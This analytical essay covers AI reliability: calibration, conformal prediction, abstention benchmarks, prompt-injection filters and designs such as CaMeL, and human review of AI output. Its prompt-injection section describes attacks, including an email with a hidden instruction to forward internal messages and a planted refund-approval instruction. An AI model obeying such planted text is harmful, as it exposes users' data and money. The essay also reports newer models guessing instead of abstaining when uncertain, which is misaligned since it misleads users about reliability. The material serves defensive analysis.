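Developers can repair poor calibration more easily than poor discrimination. If a model's confidence ranks questions correctly but is always too high, they can test it on questions with known answers, find the reported confidence at which 90% of answers are right, and use that as the threshold. In a similar approach, Moon asked each model, in a new chat, whether its own answer was correct, converted the result into a probability of being right, and had an ordinary program apply the threshold. At t = 0.5, this clearly beat letting the models choose between answering and "I abstain". But a threshold fitted under one operational profile may not suit another. When Moon fitted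 the conversion to one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the method did worse than the models' own choices at t = 0.75.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

With conformal prediction, a system returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. This guarantee holds whatever the quality of the system's confidence figures.

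To set this up for multiple-choice questions, a developer collects 99 questions with known answers and scores the model on each one. The score is one minus the probability the model gives to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as a cutoff. For a new question, the system scores each option as one minus the model's probability for that option, then returns every option that scores at or below the cutoff.

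If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. With n questions and an allowed failure rate of α, the cutoff is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces larger sets.

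If a system answers when the set contains one option and abstains when it contains several, its answers can be wrong more than 10% of the time, because the 90% is an average over all questions. Suppose half of the questions produce sets with all four options, which always include the right one. The other half could produce single answers that are wrong 20% of the time, and the sets would still include the right answer 90% of the time overall.

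The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. Suppose nine tenths of a shop's customers write in English and the rest in another language. The sets contain the right answer for 94% of the English questions and 54% of the others. The overall rate is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%, which meets the guarantee. But customers in the smaller group get a set without the right answer 46% of the time, nearly eight times as often as the English speakers.

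If the developers know about the two groups and have enough questions with known answers from both, they can set a separate cutoff for each. This does not protect groups that nobody thought of. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% on each individual question unless its sets are too large to be useful. The payment cap in the refund program is a much stronger guarantee because it blocks an excessive payment on every request.

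The 90% is also an average over possible choices of the 99 questions. With so few questions, the true rate for a particular cutoff typically differs from 90% by about three points. The argument fails if the new questions come from a different source, as when customers' needs change or someone picks questions to defeat the system.

### Do newer models abstain better?

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule with t = 0.5. A model that always abstains would score zero, and the best models now score far higher. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that only three leading models scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but answered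 about 49% of the questions wrongly. A year later, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also from Artificial Analysis, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, on a revised set of questions that lowered most models' scores.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. This rate is easy to misread, because a model that answers 99% of questions correctly and the other 1% wrongly has a hallucination rate of 100%. The error rate is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right.

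Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the revised benchmark, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. It had less knowledge or guessed less often, and it made roughly a fifth as many errors as Fable 5.1. With nine points off for each wrong answer, Fable 5.1 would score about −130 per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon about +17. Under that penalty, Gemini would score higher than a program that always abstains, which none of the four models in the 2026 experiment did.

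Newer models can abstain less than the ones they replace. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5.1 reached 67.2% accuracy on the original version of the benchmark, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The shares of right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points, so the net score did not change. A user who minded errors more than missing answers would have been better off with the older model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 also answers more often when it is uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate to 50%.

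By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92%, with only a modest gain in accuracy. In April, Artificial Analysis had ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, but only third on net score. These differences suggest that developers' choices strongly affect how often a model abstains.

Models that reason at length before answering also fail to abstain reliably. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, possibly because the extra reasoning helped them recognise gaps in their knowledge. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined almost none. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test, covers questions that have no good answer, for example because information is missing. According to *EARS* (2026), the test's main result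 is that even strong reasoning models often answer when they should abstain.

### When abstaining costs too much

A system can have a low hallucination rate and still be useless because it abstains too often. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in September 2026, at 1%. A program that always abstained would have a rate of zero. The small models that Moon tested had the same problem. They answered 35% to 61% of the questions correctly when they had to answer all of them, so an abstention rate of 91% loses most of their correct answers.

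The net score gives no credit for such caution, but its threshold of 0.5 doesn't suit every use, and neither does accuracy's threshold of zero. A sensible threshold depends on how much an abstention costs compared with a wrong answer. Suppose that whenever the refund program abstains, an employee decides the request correctly at a cost of $2. If a wrong decision costs $10, the program should answer only when (1 − p) × $10 is less than $2, so its confidence p must be above 80%. In general, the threshold is one minus the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. If abstaining costs as much as being wrong, the threshold is zero and accuracy is the right measure.

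For a request where a mistake would cost $100,000, the same formula gives a threshold of 99.998%. By the rule of three, the shop would need about 150,000 such answers without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the program is right at least that often. It would do better to send every request of that kind to an employee, whatever the program's confidence.

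## Filters against instructions planted by attackers

People who ask a model factual questions usually want correct answers, but an AI agent that reads email or web pages also receives text from people who want it to fail. These attackers can study how it fails and choose their words accordingly.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read while working for someone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent may treat the instruction as part of the request and forward the messages. The refund program from the first section would have the same problem if it read customers' emails, because a customer could plant an instruction to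 approve the refund.

Developers defend agents with filters, which inspect incoming text or the agent's next action and block whatever looks like an attack. They also train models to ignore planted instructions. Both defences work most of the time, so developers report their success as a rate, such as 99% of attacks blocked.

### Repeated and reused attacks

An attacker needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

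| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Each extra nine in a filter's block rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, means an attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That matters much more to an attacker who writes every message by hand than to one whose software sends thousands.

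Real attempts are not independent of one another. In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan tried strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth. Presumably repetition helped less because the model resisted some attacks almost every time and often failed to resist others. But this also means that an attack that has worked once will probably work again.

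Suppose a shop tests a filter on 10,000 different attacks and it blocks 9,990. An attacker who finds one of the other ten can send it to every shop that uses the filter, and the filter may then block almost none of the attacks it receives. The 99.9% applies to the attacks the tester chose, but in real use the attacker sets the operational profile. The attacker can also search for a working attack in advance on their own copy of the agent, where the shop never sees the failed attempts. Anthropic points out that the attacker in its example doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

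### Why 99% can be a failing grade

Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, disagrees with the many developers who think a 99% defence is worth having because no security measure is perfect. His counterexample is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. On a badly written website, a visitor can type a command into a box meant for a name, and the database will carry it out. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the program's command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never treats the text as a command.

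According to Willison, parameterised queries give complete protection when developers apply them correctly, and developers who make a mistake can fix it and restore that protection. He argues that if the defence were only 99% effective, nothing people do online with a database would be safe. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he also discusses vendors who claim their products catch 95% of prompt injections, and calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security.

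The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against expecting a similar cure for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), its technical director for platforms research, explains that a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to prioritize its user's instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore prefers to treat an agent as a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its powers on the attacker's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve the problem, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved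 browser-based prompt injection*.

Willison's argument is too strong as a rule for all of security. A thief has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a four-digit bank PIN with one random try, but PINs still work because the bank blocks the card after a few wrong guesses and the PIN for one card doesn't work on the next. Filters for agents usually have neither advantage. Attackers can practise in private for as long as they like, and an attack that works on one customer's agent may work on every agent built on the same model.

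### What developers report

OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, in which a user tries to override instructions that have priority, from indirect ones, in which the instructions arrive through an email, web page or file. In October 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), which means 0.01% and 2.87% succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in August. If the tests are comparable, the newer model cut successful direct attacks by about four fifths, but successful indirect attacks, the main danger for agents, by only about a quarter. TechRepublic adds that these rates are shares of attempts in test environments, not the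 probability of a real breach.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 reports a test with a fixed set of 1,804 prompt injections. Gray Swan selected them from entries to its public competitions because they worked well across different models. They cover 37 scenarios and aim at serious harm, such as stealing data or making payments. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other developers' models, the lowest success rate for 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

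Changing the set of attacks can change the score considerably. In July, Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% at 15 attempts on an earlier version of this benchmark (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). In September, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added, its rate was 4.8%.

Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security, so it also reports a harder test with an automated attacker from Gray Swan. The attacker learned from 40 programming scenarios by attacking earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts at each scenario against the new models. The filter in this table is a set of "probes" that check the agent's tool results for planted instructions before the agent acts on them. All three models used extended reasoning.

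| Model | Successful attempts without and with the filter | Scenarios broken without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% to 2.05% | 31 to 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% to 0.39% | 27 to 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% to 0.09% | 7 to 5 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the filter stopped 78% of otherwise successful attempts but reduced the number of scenarios the attacker could break by only 42%. The second figure matters more to a company whose agent works in one of those scenarios. With the filter, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. If all attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have broken 39 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker broke 18, so the successes were concentrated in fewer than half of the scenarios. By the rule of three, a scenario in which all 200 attempts failed could still have a success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt.

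The models also rank differently on the two tests. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed attacks, but the trained attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 more than three times as often as against Opus 5. In the fixed benchmark's programming scenarios, an attacker given 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded only 0.3% of the time. A buyer who saw only that number would have badly overestimated the model's resistance to a determined attacker.

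Anthropic says it designed the harder test to favor the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts may give them away. But Gray Swan did not retrain its attacker against the new models, so a real attacker who did might succeed more often.

A model's resistance to planted instructions also depends on the kind of work it is doing. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, VentureBeat reports. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. Buyers can rarely make such comparisons between companies. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for repeated attempts in several kinds of work, while OpenAI gave a single score for known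 attacks and Google published no injection test for Gemini.

Progress is also uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outside researchers found Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards less effective at blocking prompt injection and criticised Anthropic for placing this beneath a reassuring headline. Yet Mythos 5 did better than the earlier Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

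### When no attack succeeds

Some recent tests have found no successful attacks. Opus 5 resisted attack in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. Willison describes a challenge in which people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant built on Opus 4.6 and failed to extract its secret. If those emails were a fair sample of future attacks, the rule of three would put the success rate below one in 2,000. But the emails include only attacks that those people thought of, and Willison says the result doesn't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

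Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, supports that caution. In its auto mode, a filter approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack it in 72 scenarios, and all 720 attempts failed. In August 2026, the same month that Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its plans, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he said worked 80% of the time. The attack exploited the environment in which the agent ran code. As Willison acknowledges, it wasn't a prompt injection in the usual sense, because the agent never followed instructions from the attacker's website. The 720 failures are therefore more credible as a test of prompt injection, but that wouldn't help a user whose computer the attacker had taken over.

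In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published academic defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

### A filter trained on its own failures

Developers can search for a filter's failures themselves and train it on what they find. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tried this, hoping to build a filter that almost never failed. Its paper *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes a language model that continued short passages of fiction and a classifier that had to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. The injuries were a harmless stand-in for failures that would be catastrophic in real use.

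The researchers set a very strict threshold, so the classifier rejected a continuation even if it judged an injury unlikely. On ordinary passages, very few injuries got through, and the quality of the accepted text hardly suffered. The classifier also rejected some text that contained no injuries, and all four versions that the researchers compared rejected a sentence about a cracked mirror.

Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier would miss, and some contractors used a tool that suggested promising wording changes. After the researchers trained the classifier on these examples, finding a new failure with the tool took 26 minutes on average, up from 13. Without the tool, it took 44 minutes, up from 20. The training made no difference to performance on ordinary passages.

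If an attacker paid someone $30 an hour to find attacks, the training would have raised the cost of a working attack from $6.50 to $13. That could discourage an attacker who needs a new attack for every victim, but not one who can reuse the same attack. The researchers concluded that the field needed stronger tools for finding failures and better ways to measure very high reliability. In a later retrospective, Redwood said it had fallen well short of its goal and that failures still turned up in random samples. It did not conclude that the method can't work, because poor training choices might also explain the result.

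### Limiting what planted text can do

A developer can instead assume that some attacks will get through and limit the harm they can do. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal data, but not if the developer removes any one of them. In its "Rule of Two", which Willison discusses in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Meta broadens the third item to include any action that changes something, and advises giving an unsupervised agent no more than two of the three.

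David C recommends a similar rule, in which a model that processes someone's text has only that person's privileges. An agent that reads a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could already do. This protects the shop well but prevents the agent from doing much of the work people want from it.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL to keep more of that usefulness (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to send the accountant the invoice that Anna mentions in her latest email.

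1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches Anna's latest email, finds the invoice's name in it, opens that file and sends it to the accountant's address in the user's contacts.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line requires someone to understand Anna's email, the interpreter passes the email to a second model. This model has no tools and can only fill in a blank, in this case the invoice's name.
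4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Anything computed from that value inherits the label.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy that the developers wrote in advance. One policy might forbid sending a file to an address that came from an email. If an action would break the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

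Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in Anna's email for the agent to send every invoice to a stranger. Even if this misleads the second model, the model can only return a wrong name. The program already exists, so the planted text can't add a step to it, and at worst the accountant receives the wrong file.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add actions to the program or move data in a way the policy forbids, even if the second model is fooled. Like the payment cap in the refund program, this guarantee depends on ordinary code rather than a model's judgment. A sandbox, which restricts what the whole agent can reach, is less precise. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because it checks where the data came from.

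The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest, that the interpreter works correctly and that the labels and policies are right. If users approve every exception without reading it, the policy gives no protection. CaMeL also doesn't protect the content of an answer, so planted text can still make a summary false. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python, such as its error handling, make it hard to analyse a program in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. That objection concerns the programming language more than the design, but the guarantee still depends on the implementation.

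On AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with this protection, compared with 84% for an agent without it. A developer who judged the two agents by accuracy would therefore choose the unprotected one. Some of the loss is hard to avoid. For example, if a user asks the agent to do whatever the boss's latest email says, nobody can write the program before reading the email.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have this difficulty at nearly every step, since they look at the screen to decide where to click next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to these agents by having a model write a plan before it sees any untrusted content, with branches for the situations it expects. This keeps planted instructions out of the plan, but a deceptive screen can still steer the agent down the wrong branch. The protected agents kept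 at most 57% of the performance of leading models, a much larger loss than CaMeL had on AgentDojo.

Simpler limits can have gaps too. Anthropic let Claude's chat assistant open only web addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, so that an attacker couldn't hide stolen data in an address. But the assistant could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and in July 2026 Willison reported that a researcher had used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception, which closed that route completely. This is the kind of repair Willison had in mind with SQL. Training a filter on the researcher's web page might have stopped only pages that resembled it.

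### When an imperfect filter is enough

Filters remain useful for work that can't be fully planned in advance. A programming agent, for example, may have to read an error message before deciding what to do next. Against the trained attacker, Anthropic's filter protected 13 scenarios that Fable 5.1 alone did not. An attacker who needs more attempts also leaves more evidence. David C recommends logging an agent's failed actions, because attackers will probably have to refine their method and the company may notice the attackers before they succeed.

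Developers can also combine filters. Anthropic separately checks the data coming into Claude Code and the actions going out. An attack has to get past both checks, but the second check adds less protection if they share a weakness. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Microsoft marks untrusted text, scans it for attacks and adds measures that limit the damage. The article treats a 1% attack success rate against Anthropic's browser agent as a meaningful risk, even after the company improved its safeguards.

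A filter may also be better than the realistic alternative, which is asking a person for permission. In a study of 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous action when Claude Code asked for permission. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 89% of those actions.

A filter's value depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. Suppose attackers send the refund agent 1,000 planted instructions a month and 3% succeed. If each successful attack gains only a $20 refund, the shop loses $600 a month, and a filter that stops four fifths of the successful attacks saves $480 of that. If the agent can also send out the customer database, one successful attack could leak all of it. With the filter, each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, so if attempts are independent, there is still a 99.8% chance that at least one succeeds each month. Removing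 the agent's access to the database would prevent the leak even if the filter missed an attack.

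## People who check an AI's work

A shop can also have employees check an agent's decisions before they take effect. The agent's errors then do harm only if the reviewer misses them, so the Princeton researchers hold an agent that assists people to a lower standard of reliability than one that replaces them. Many companies depend on such checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

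Suppose the refund program gets 10% of requests wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those errors, so customers receive wrong decisions on 1% of requests. An update then halves the program's error rate to 5%, but the reviewers come to trust it and catch only 60% of its errors. Customers now receive wrong decisions on 2% of requests (5% × 40%), twice the rate before the update.

| | Program's error rate | Errors reviewers catch | Wrong decisions that get through |
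|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| After, with the same care | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| After, at break-even | 5% | 80% | 1% |
| After, with less care | 5% | 60% | 2% |

Suppose a program's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and reviewers used to catch 90% of its errors, so 1% of its outputs reached customers with an error. Reviewers must now catch at least 80% of errors to keep that figure from rising, because 5% × (1 − 80%) = 1%. In general, when the error rate halves, reviewers can miss up to twice the share of errors they used to before customers are worse off. If the error rate fell to 1%, no more errors than before could get through even if nobody checked, so only more moderate improvements can leave customers worse off.

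The catch rate can also fall even if reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose half of a system's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and reviewers catch all of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones. An update that removes only the obvious errors halves the error rate but lowers the catch rate from 90% to 80%, so the same number of errors get through.

### Why reviewers relax

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the difficulty of monitoring automation in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Earlier experiments had found that even highly motivated people can pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Operators also stop monitoring a machine properly once it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge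 also pointed out that companies install automation because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

Errors are harder to spot when they are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. The students weren't checking an AI, but the errors that an AI's checkers look for also become rarer as the AI improves.

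Reviewers can sensibly check somewhat less as an AI becomes more accurate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost if an error is missed. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the ideal reviewer checks each for about 12 minutes and catches 92% of errors. If 5% do, the reviewer checks for nine minutes and catches 83%. Either way, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better AI saves time but doesn't reduce that share until its error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking stops being worthwhile.

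The ideal reviewer therefore relaxes just enough to break even. In this model, a reviewer whose catch rate falls to 60% believes the AI is wrong about 2% of the time when the true rate is 5%. Lijo tested such overconfidence in an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures each. When Lijo told it the error rate was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The test doesn't show whether people respond the same way.

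### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

The best-known experiment on people is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability, which a standard international test had measured. Some recruiters worked alone, while others got advice from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it first. The results below are calculated from the published estimates for the last 32 applications.

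| AI's accuracy | Advice followed | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| 100% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

There is strong evidence that recruiters paid less attention to applications when they had the better AI, but only weak evidence that their decisions were worse. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the difference was borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

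Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, so the recruiters who used it lowered accuracy by about 11 points. He adds that the instructions described the better AI in warmer terms, which may have influenced recruiters more than the percentages did. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

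Recruiters' overall accuracy was almost the same with both AIs, but they made very different kinds of mistakes. If an AI gives yes-or-no advice, a recruiter who rejects it is right only when the AI is wrong. The table therefore implies that recruiters accepted wrong advice on about 7% of applications with the better AI and about 1% with the worse one. They rejected right advice on 18% with the better AI and 23% with the worse one. The 1% seems too low for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size. Still, the figures suggest that the better AI led to more of the errors that a reviewer is supposed to stop, offset by fewer rejections of right advice.

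### Checking a coding agent

More recent experiments show that reviewers can miss many errors even when they are trying to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions warned that passing those tests did not guarantee correct code.

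Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They went beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 cases, but often only by rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases and failed to recognise it in five of those. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

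A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task on which the tests had failed, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the result is suggestive at best. The experiment also did not vary how often the agent was wrong, so it shows that reviewers can be confident and mistaken, but not that a more accurate agent makes them worse at reviewing.

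*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) similarly found that, in writing tasks, people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts were generally less accurate when the work contained planted errors than when it was correct.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer also needs the skill to recognise an error, and skills fade without practice. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may be inexperienced again by the time it fails. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

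The most widely discussed recent evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyn and colleagues. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before clinics introduced the AI, but in only 22.4% of those they did without it after they had grown used to it.

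That is a fall of about a fifth, but the study cannot show that the AI caused it. It compared two periods without a group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the fall. It also cannot separate lost skill from reduced effort, or show whether the effect would last if the doctors stopped using AI, because they were still using it for other patients.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after doctors stop using AI. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

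| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. For experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The earlier study's result converts to a 27% fall in odds, just outside that range. The trial therefore makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely, although it used a different measure and could have missed a smaller loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in the earlier study may be temporary. A temporary effect would still matter to a reviewer who works with AI every day.

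### Updates that move the errors

People who use a system for long enough learn where it goes wrong. An update can make that knowledge misleading, even if the new version is more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts its predictions for them.

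In a game that tested the idea, an AI labelled objects as defective or not, and online workers could accept each label or work out the right answer themselves. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and working out the answer earned nothing. At first the AI was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted every label would break even on average. Its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as mislabelling all blue squares.

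In one experiment, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Workers did better if the update only removed errors. If it introduced errors on objects the AI used to label correctly, they did worse than workers who had no update, at least until they learned the new pattern of errors.

The reason is that a worker earns $0.04 for accepting a correct label but loses $0.16 for accepting a wrong one. A worker who knows the AI's weak spots accepts 80 labels in 100, all correct, and earns $3.20. Suppose that after the update, all 15 errors per 100 fall among the labels this worker accepts. The worker then earns only 65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16 = $0.20. If the update had only removed errors, the worker would still have earned $3.20 without learning anything new, and could have earned $3.40 by also accepting the corrected labels.

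Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example it is 65/80, or 81%. They trained models to predict repeat offending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, using 200 past cases, then retrained them on 5,000. The scores ranged from 40% to 76%. A model trained on only 200 cases is probably right by luck quite often, so errors may change less between versions of a mature product than these scores suggest.

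Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version with an added penalty for errors the old version did not make. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tuned the penalty to each user, and the gains varied widely between users.

Updates still cause regressions in recent products. An update caused Waymo's school-bus fault, for example. Claude Fable 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Fable 5, so someone who relied on Fable 5 to say when it didn't know would get less warning from the newer model. The two models' benchmark totals aren't enough to calculate a compatibility score, because they don't show how many questions Fable 5 got right but Fable 5.1 got wrong.

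### When AI made the team better

Medical screening provides good evidence that people and AI can do better together. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to have their mammograms read with AI support or by standard double reading. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and are the closest available measure of what both the AI and the radiologist missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the extra detections were not accompanied by more missed cancers. In two randomized trials of colonoscopy, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

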